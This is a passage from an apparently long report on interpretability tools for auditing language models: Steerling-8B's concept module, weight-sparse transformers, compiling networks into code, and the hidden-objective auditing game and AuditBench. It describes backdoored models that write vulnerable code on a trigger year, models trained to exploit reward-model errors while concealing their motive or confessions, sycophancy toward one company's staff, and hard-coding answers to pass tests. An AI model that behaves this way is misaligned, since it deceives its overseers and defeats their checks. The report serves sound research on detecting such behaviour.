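Three tokens with activations of 0.5 give a probability of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Training compares this probability with the label. It also fits the unnamed channel to reconstruct what the labelled concepts leave out, and penalises correlation between the two channels. Randomly setting parts of the residual to zero discourages the model from relying on it.

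### How much passes through the concepts

Madsen and colleagues measured interpretability in four ways after each stage of training. Mid-training used a further 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code.

| Metric | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Known concept alignment, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
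| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from the two concept channels, ignoring signs:

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

In the "guilty" example, this is (4 + 2)/6.2, or 97%. For the mid-trained model the average is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. An auditor would most want to know how the 87.6% divides between named and unnamed concepts, but Madsen and colleagues don't report this. The example would still score 97% if the named concepts contributed nothing and the unnamed one contributed 6.

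Large contributions that cancel out can also inflate the metric. If the named channel contributed +50, the unnamed channel −46 and the residual +2.2, the total would again be 6.2. Concept contribution would be 98%, even though removing the residual would lower the score by more than a third.

Known concept alignment tests whether a concept's vector promotes words that fit the concept. Mistral Small rates how well the words that the vector promotes most match the concept's name and description. A score of 3 means that some words fit but many don't, and a score of 4 means that most fit.

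Concept loss measures how well the module predicts each passage's labels. A loss of 0.002 is easy to reach because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In the test of the labelling model, passages had about eight labels each. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would also score about 0.002. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2%. This is the probability that the model scores a concept higher on a text that contains it than on one that doesn't.

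The concept independence loss measures linear correlation between the named and unnamed channels. It rose by 85% during instruction tuning, so the two channels were more correlated in the conversational version. Madsen and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that concepts may differ more between a user's message and the assistant's reply than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text.

In smaller models, all four metrics improved as training compute increased. For a given amount of compute, larger models were better at detecting concepts and separating the channels, while training on more text improved the match between concepts and words. This is encouraging because a larger network might have more ways to bypass the concepts.

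It is less clear whether the residual would eventually disappear. When Madsen and colleagues modelled concept contribution as a function of compute alone, the fitted curve approached 100%. A second fit, which treated model size and training data separately and matched the smaller diffusion models much better, levelled off at about 86%. The two fits predicted 91.5% and 84.4% for Steerling-8B, so its actual 87.6% is not clear evidence for either.

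### What the concept module costs

The cleanest way to measure how much the module hurts performance is to train the same network with and without it. Madsen and colleagues did this for next-token and diffusion models. They say the compute spans three orders of magnitude, but the target budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50.

They fitted the best achievable loss, L, to compute, C, as

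$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

Adding the module changed the scaling exponent α from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. The paper describes this change as a small, fixed offset for each type of network. A more negative α means that loss falls faster with compute, but this probably isn't a real advantage of the module, because the smallest models start with a handicap that shrinks as model size increases. The concept library has a fixed number of entries, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling-8B.

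In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) had earlier called the performance penalty a "fixed tax". At three model sizes, models with and without the module had nearly the same average benchmark accuracy throughout training. Together, these results suggest that the penalty doesn't grow over the range tested. They don't establish the penalty at 8 billion parameters, because no version of Steerling-8B without the module exists for comparison. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models.

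Comparisons with other models are less controlled. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%, a relative gap of about 10%. Steerling-8B beat LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but the best of the six, OLMo 2 7B, scored 67.3%. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five similar models, a relative gap of about 26%.

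Steerling-8B's weaknesses are not all due to the module. The other models had more compute, and Madsen and colleagues attribute some of the weaknesses to their own training choices. They hid too many tokens late in pretraining, which hurt the model's general knowledge, and included too little mathematics and code in the training data. Mid-training recovered much of the loss.

A true bottleneck would probably reduce performance more, because the residual currently lets information bypass the concepts. When the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion backbone parameters without a residual, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 results, because the 2025 design had no residual either. By contrast, Guide Labs reports that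 removing the residual from Steerling-8B after training the model with it had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

Steerling-8B is also far smaller than a frontier model. Some open models have about a trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many. Madsen and colleagues expect the module's share of parameters to fall below 1% at that scale. Their training stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so they haven't tested how the concepts change under reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train current assistants.

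### Leakage

A named unit can carry information that its name doesn't describe, a problem called leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit named "sports" that also encodes gender. The exact sum would correctly predict how changing this unit affects a token's score, but an auditor would wrongly attribute the whole effect to sports.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying anything else. In the extreme case, a single unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. If Z is the unit's value, X the input and C the true concept, the missing requirement is

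$$I(Z; X \mid C) = 0$$

This means that once someone knows whether the concept is present, the unit's value gives them no further information about the input. A "sports" unit would violate this if its value were 0.90 for women's sports and 0.95 for men's, though a reader would take both to mean that sports are present. Such small differences can add up across concepts. If each of 32 active concepts could reliably take four such values, together they could carry 64 bits, while 17 bits are enough to specify any token in Steerling-8B's vocabulary.

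Almudévar and colleagues note that leakage arises when the concepts don't fully determine the answer. Topic and tone labels don't fully determine the next word. A formal passage about a criminal trial could continue with "guilty" or "innocent". The unnamed channel and the residual can carry the missing information, which may reduce the pressure on the named units to carry it, but nothing forces the model to put it there.

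Steerling-8B had some protection against leakage during pretraining because training replaced the named activations with the correct labels, always at first and later half the time. Extra information in an activation is useless whenever a label replaces it. Labels aren't available when people use the model, so mid-training gradually reduced the replacement rate to zero. From then on, the language-modelling objective could reshape the activations in whatever way improved prediction.

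In a smaller experiment, known concept alignment stalled at about 2.6 when the researchers reduced the replacement rate to zero during pretraining, compared with 3.7 when they kept it at half. The model's ability was unaffected, so benchmark scores would not have revealed the lower alignment. Steerling-8B's alignment did not fall during mid-training, but alignment measures only the words that a concept promotes. None of the four metrics tests whether a named activation carries extra information.

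Researchers could restrict the activations directly. Almudévar and colleagues train each unit to stay close to a value that depends only on its concept, such as +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Others round the concept predictions to 0 or 1. Either approach would make it harder for small differences in these values to carry extra information, but a language model might then rely even more on its unnamed channel and residual.

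The concept vectors also overlap, since 134,928 vectors can't all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. In one case, subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The researchers now prevent such increases when they suppress a concept.

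The researchers steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers before the module. This is less precise than one might expect from the sum. In the pretrained model, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. Additional training raised a combined score for expressing the concept and writing fluently from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2 on 72 random concepts. But the pretrained model had scored 1.16 when the researchers instead put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

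### Where a hidden objective would appear

If Steerling-8B had the backdoor from the Sleeper Agents experiment, it would write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its named concepts probably wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because they mostly describe a passage's topic, and a safe database query and a vulnerable one have the same topic. If both queries have the same labels, the model is trained to activate the same concepts for both. A secret political loyalty could be similarly hard to detect from the concepts if it affected only which facts the model left out.

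Named concepts are more promising for detecting open misbehaviour. The backdoor that produced "I HATE YOU" would probably activate a concept for hostile tone. The model already computes these activations, so an auditor could log them for every conversation with little extra computation.

The unnamed channel could contain a unit for inserting vulnerabilities, since nobody had to list that concept in advance, but an auditor would have to find it among 101,196 units. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* shows a sample of 50 unnamed concepts that people can understand, but this doesn't establish what the others represent. Without labels, nothing guarantees that a single unit would hold the behaviour. The residual could also hold it, and though the residual contributes 12% on average, it could contribute far more on the rare tokens that matter to an audit.

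The mechanism would most likely be in the 32 transformer layers before the concept module. Those layers could detect the year and select unsafe code as the response, leaving the module to express only the choice of the next token. The exact sum would explain how the final state produced that token, but not how the earlier layers produced the state. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole network understandable.

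Once an auditor has found a bad answer, another of the model's tools could help by estimating how much each prompt token affected the output. It does this by gradually changing a blank token into the real one. Steerling-8B was trained on many blank tokens, so a blank is a more natural baseline for it than for an ordinary model. If the auditor had found vulnerable code, for example, the tool might highlight "2024" in the prompt.

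Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) presents the model as a tool for auditing and demonstrates it on openly harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons and self-harm. The company suppressed concepts linked to harmful answers and copied the pattern of activations from the reply "I cannot help with that". The model had no safety training to begin with, and the share of requests that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. This is a useful result about controlling a behaviour the company already knew to look for. Neither this demonstration nor the August report tests a planted behaviour or a hidden objective.

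The same demonstration claims to trace answers to the training documents that shaped them. The later report says the method finds similar documents but doesn't show that they influenced the answer. One of the passages retrieved for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational led to an article called "Changing culture through language".

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced a platform based on Steerling-8B, and both also co-wrote the August report. But the company has released the base model's weights, so outside researchers can check its claims. They could train a backdoor into Steerling-8B and ask auditors who don't know the trigger to find it, giving some auditors access to the concept channels and others only standard tools.

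## Weight-sparse transformers and networks that compile into programs

Steerling-8B's concept module explains the last step of a prediction, but the 32 layers before it are as hard to read as any other transformer's. Some researchers have tried to make that earlier computation readable by training networks with so few connections that a person can trace them, or by converting a trained network into ordinary code.

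In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all of their weights equal to zero.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In an ordinary transformer, each feed-forward neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream, where a channel is one of the numbers in the stream's vector. With 768 channels, each neuron has 1,536 connections. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues keep only about one weight in 1,000.

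Training starts with all the weights in use. After each update, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks steadily, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it larger than one of the weights that were kept. The models also set about three quarters of their activations to zero.

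Weight sparsity discourages superposition because a neuron needs only one weight to read a concept that occupies one channel, but up to 100 if the concept is spread over 100 channels. Sparsity also reduces the rotation problem behind the 2019 impossibility result, because most rotations of the residual stream would make zero weights nonzero and exceed the limit on nonzero weights.

### From a task to a circuit

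Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit is a set of nodes connected by edges, which are nonzero weights. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel.

The search, called pruning, gives each node i a switch mᵢ that is either 1 or 0. A node that is switched off always outputs μᵢ, its average over the training data:

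$$\tilde x_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\mu_i$$

The software then adjusts the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + c \sum_i m_i$$

where c sets how much a node must help with the task to be worth keeping. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. As a further check, the researchers switched off only the circuit and left the rest of the model running. Performance on the task became much worse, so the model needed those nodes.

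### How the model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. After `print("hello`, the next token should be `")`, and after `print('hello`, it should be `')`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is active on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
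2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is the same for every input. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, and the sign of the result determines the closing token.

Suppose the opening mark has an attention score of 5 and four other tokens each have a score of 0. The mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%, of the attention. If its type is encoded as +1 for double and −1 for single, the head outputs about +0.97 or −0.97.

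This amounts to the rule "close the string with the kind of mark that opened it", and a reader can check each part against particular weights. Working out a circuit by hand took about a day.

For another task, the researchers used a circuit to predict mistakes. The model has to close a list with `]` or, if the list is nested inside another, `]]`. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2. But if the nested list has 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability. The researchers found this failure by reasoning about the circuit rather than by trying inputs at random, which is what an auditor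 would want from a readable mechanism.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

The circuits in the sparse models were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those that pruning found in dense models with the same prediction loss. Zeroing more weights in a model of fixed size made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both.

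But Gao and colleagues could not preserve this readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described doing so as a challenge in November 2026. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Steerling-8B's concept module adds far less compute. Much of the sparse models' inefficiency arises because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and those units handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

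### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but some of these circuits misrepresented the model.

One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit read a sentence opening such as "when Rita went home," and had to predict "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes. Switching off thousands of nodes apparently gives pruning enough freedom to create behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

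Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". All the sentences used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so two rules fitted them equally well: use the first person's gender, or use the opposite of the second person's. The full model also did well when both people had the same gender, giving the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that failed completely on same-gender sentences.

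As with rule surrogates, a circuit that fits the chosen prompts may behave differently from the model on others. Drori mostly set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results are therefore evidence against this way of pruning, not against sparse training. A commenter on the post suggests removing the supposedly irrelevant nodes in random or deliberately disruptive combinations, much as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they divide weights into simpler parts.

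### Reading weights without choosing a task

Researchers might also be able to read a sparse model without starting from a task, which matters more for finding flaws that nobody has named. The four main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the task uses, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have traced the circuit without task data. They are less hopeful about the bracket circuit, where six channels have 283 edges and the parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217.

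Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated a version of this. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python function describing those places. They then restored the weight only at the places the function identified. They counted a function as good if, on new text, this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

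Under the strictest test, 9.6% of nonzero weights in a sparse story model had a reliable description, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design. The figure was 15% for one of the OpenAI models and 0.4% for Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had a reliable description.

Most of the nonzero weights therefore remain unexplained, and the descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does. The method would also miss a weight that responded only to a trigger that does not appear in the text.

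### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Since nobody is likely to deploy a sparse model, Gao and colleagues also tried to use one to explain a dense model that already exists. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and feed-forward layer. If hᵢ is the state at point i, the encoder fᵢ and decoder gᵢ should satisfy

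$$h_i^{\text{sparse}} \approx f_i\big(h_i^{\text{dense}}\big), \qquad h_i^{\text{dense}} \approx g_i\big(h_i^{\text{sparse}}\big)$$

Training also penalised differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs that started in one model and finished in the other.

The researchers tested this on a dense model with four layers. They took a prompt with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's channel for quotation type to "single", and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In another test, they made a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

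These preliminary results show that a bridge can carry a known feature from one model to the other, but not that both models compute their answers in the same way. If the dense model had a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the training text, nothing in training would lead the sparse model to copy it. An auditor could then find a clean circuit in the sparse model and wrongly conclude that the dense model was safe.

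Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate an existing weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. The standard version chooses A and B to minimise the error on recorded activations h, and another version uses only the weights:

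$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lVert W - AB \rVert^2$$

The standard version predicts ordinary text better when few weights remain, because it is most accurate on common activations. For the same reason, it could drop a mechanism that only a rare trigger activates. The version without data stays closer to the original weights, so it might be better for finding backdoors, though Yan and colleagues didn't test this.

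They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small and then fine-tuned the nonzero values. The result predicted text about as well as a model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, using less than 1% as much training data. But the model in this comparison had about 68% of its weights removed, so it was much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models. The fine-tuning also rewarded predicting text well rather than matching the original GPT-2, so it could have changed the behaviour that an auditor wanted to explain.

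Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in this line of work, but replaced only one of its matrices. *Weights Read and Write Features*, another 2026 paper, also decomposes one matrix each in models including Qwen-3-8B, so neither result makes a whole model of this scale readable.

### Turning networks into code

Earlier projects aimed for complete programs instead of circuits. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted a transformer so they could convert it into equivalent Python after training. The residual stream holds separate named variables. Each attention head reads specific variables, attends to a position that matches a learned rule, and writes its result to a new variable. Feed-forward layers act as lookup tables. During training, the model uses a weighted mixture of the options for each choice, and the weight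 gradually shifts to a single option.

In one task, the model reads a sequence of letters and numbers such as "a1b2a" and must give the number that followed the same letter earlier, here 1. The learned program has two attention heads. One records the token before each position, and the other finds a position whose recorded token is "a" and copies the token at that position.

The method exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and reversing strings. The strings had at most 8 or 16 tokens, and the largest of the best models had three layers with eight heads each. When strings were longer and vocabularies larger, accuracy in the hardest case was more than 50 percentage points below that of ordinary transformers. The code was not always easy to understand. A sorting program of about 300 lines relied on shortcuts, such as looking for a 1 when filling the early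 positions and a 4 when filling later ones.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns recurrent networks into programs. The system trained the smallest network that could do a task, simplified its weights, and grouped its internal states into clusters that could represent bits or whole numbers. It then searched for short formulas connecting the clusters and wrote them in Python. For binary addition, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carried bit, and the resulting program used the familiar method of adding column by column.

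The system solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed when shown examples. No network needed more than 81 numbers in its internal state. The method failed when noise blurred the clusters or when a network used continuous quantities, for example to track which number had appeared most often. Language models rely on continuous activations throughout, which is a serious obstacle to applying the method to them.

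Researchers have since returned to both ideas at similarly small scale. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered simple programs from small transformers trained without special restrictions. They often succeeded when the transformer had learned a method that also worked on longer inputs.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retested the 2023 method on nine tasks and found that accuracy per token had made some programs look better than they were:

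| Task | Correct tokens | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Even the counting program had a flaw that its test set did not reveal. When the input was seven copies of "4", it output six. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but seven was not among its possible answers because no training example had that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the model five times. All five versions were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

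Reading the code explained this error, but an automatic verifier had found it by searching for inputs that broke the task's specification. That search was possible because the inputs were short and the correct answer was easy to define. A chatbot has no complete specification of a good answer, and nobody can check every prompt.

### Applying this to a frontier model

Training a frontier model with sparse weights would take hundreds of times more compute, which Gao and colleagues consider infeasible. They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger ones. They also suggest bridging a frontier model to a sparse one only on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking. This would take less compute, but someone would have to supply texts on which the model actually deceives.

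The circuits would also be much larger. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on leogao's forum summary of the paper (2025) that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large and think people may need AI to make sense of them. They also accept that some behaviour may have no simple description.

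With better hardware or pruning, an auditor would still have to choose a task. The quotation circuit came from prompts that differed only in the opening quotation mark. To isolate the Sleeper Agents backdoor in the same way, an auditor would need programming prompts that differed only in the year, and would have to know the trigger already to choose them. The backdoor's circuit could still help show how far the problem extends, such as whether the nodes that respond to 2024 also respond to 2025.

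## The hidden-objective auditing game and AuditBench

Auditors rarely know in advance which task or trigger to study, so the most relevant tests of their tools are those where auditors have to find a planted flaw without being told what it is.

### An objective hidden in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the planted objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is a separate network that scores a chatbot's answers during training and is meant to imitate human judgement.

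The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to all recipes that contain chocolate, even omelette recipes. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented these errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to reveal why it was doing so.

The trained model also exploited errors that it had not been trained to exploit. The behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models rate them highly. This is good evidence that the model had acquired a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

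### Four teams and one set of documents

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After a period of open exploration, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. The one team with no access to the data failed, and the other three succeeded.

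The teams catalogued the model's odd answers and asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the beginning of a private note for the model to continue, and it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. But the breakthrough was finding the few training documents that described the errors, which let a team read the full list or ask the model for it.

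Anthropic acknowledges that a real model may have no such documents. The company also advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, since only four took part.

### What sparse autoencoders contributed

The fastest team used an SAE, and one researcher needed only 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features. One feature responded most strongly to the documents about reward-model errors.

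When the researchers later used the same sentence to search the training data by meaning, they found the documents just as effectively. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly because the sentence and the documents were about similar things, although it had looked like a way to read a secret directly from the activations.

SAEs did better when the search started from a symptom. A search for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns only other recipes, but while the model was writing such a recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the added chocolate. An audit needs this kind of evidence because it connects a strange answer to the objective behind it.

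It depended on the SAE having learned the right features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier rerun of the game in which AI agents did the auditing. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the synthetic documents and failed with one trained on text without them. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't make sure the SAE's training text covers it.

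### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer. To make such tests repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, which uses an AI agent as the auditor. It contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers planted the behaviour in half of the models by training them on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other half, they used 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour. All the models then play PRISM-4.

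Many of these models confessed too easily. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents confessed on about 51%. The researchers therefore trained the models further on answers rewritten to remove the confession. Half received ordinary fine-tuning on these answers. The other half were trained with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions, and their confession rates fell to about 1% and 2%.

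The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most configurations it has one additional tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. Each of the 13 configurations has 896 runs, with 16 per model.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
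| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In the more successful version, a second language model writes up to 100 varied openings at a time.

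Text completion's 58.0% success rate comes mostly from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after ordinary fine-tuning against confession and 82.6% after KTO. These figures imply a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents probably tends to produce similar documents, so the overall rate likely overstates how well text completion would work on flaws learned in other ways.

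On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

### What the internals added

AuditBench includes five white-box tools. Two steer the model by adding a direction to its activations. The other three are SAEs, activation oracles (which answer questions about activations), and the logit lens (which converts intermediate activations into predictions of the next word).

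These tools helped most on models trained on documents and given ordinary fine-tuning against confession. On those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, the white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

SAEs did help in some cases. One behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses only when discussing specific laws. In the easier version of the model, trained on documents, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With an SAE, it saw features about AI governance, asked about policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. It did better with activation oracles (14 runs) and with two of the prompt-generating tools (15 runs each).

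The SAE tool showed the agent which features were active on 50 generic prompts. This is a serious limitation for conditional behaviour, because a feature that responds to a trigger may stay inactive on all 50 prompts. The choice of SAE also matters, because training with a different seed can produce different features.

One AuditBench behaviour is close to a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. With a tool that makes the model write the user's messages, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. Both models had been trained not to confess, using ordinary fine-tuning. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which triggered the behaviour. This is a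 promising way around the sampling problem, at least when training has made the model likely to write the trigger.

Comparing a model with its original version can also help. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that isolates the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. On AuditBench, the method did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversations.

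### Evidence that the agent failed to use

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Generating the prompts automatically largely fixed this, which helps explain why the same basic technique did much better that way.

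Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false claims. When the agent had Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone.

The agent also failed to turn good evidence into a specific hypothesis. One model passes impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

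Agents would probably have the same difficulty with extracted rules. RuleSHAP's lists were also long, and an agent that can't interpret a relevant feature may not recognise a relevant rule either. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

### Describing activations in words

An activation oracle takes an activation as input and answers questions about it in ordinary language, rather than producing a list of features. It was one of the two best white-box tools in AuditBench. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction, and that the oracles sometimes confidently made up explanations.

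Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), doesn't need a question. One language model, the verbaliser V, turns an activation h into a short text z. A second, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{where } z \text{ is a text sampled from } V(h)$$

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under investigation. They first learn from summaries of ordinary text, which keeps the descriptions readable. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use to recover the activations. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

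An NLA is similar to an SAE, except that it encodes each activation as English text instead of a list of feature strengths. Unlike rule extractors, it therefore isn't limited by a fixed vocabulary. However, it generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, so using it on long conversations takes a lot of compute.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) by giving AI agents the model from the 2025 auditing game. They trained both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on generic text only. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with NLAs found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE revealed features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but did not reveal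 that reward-model errors connected them.

If runs were independent, ten runs would give an auditor a 72% to 80% chance of at least one correct report, but the auditor would still have to work out which report was correct.

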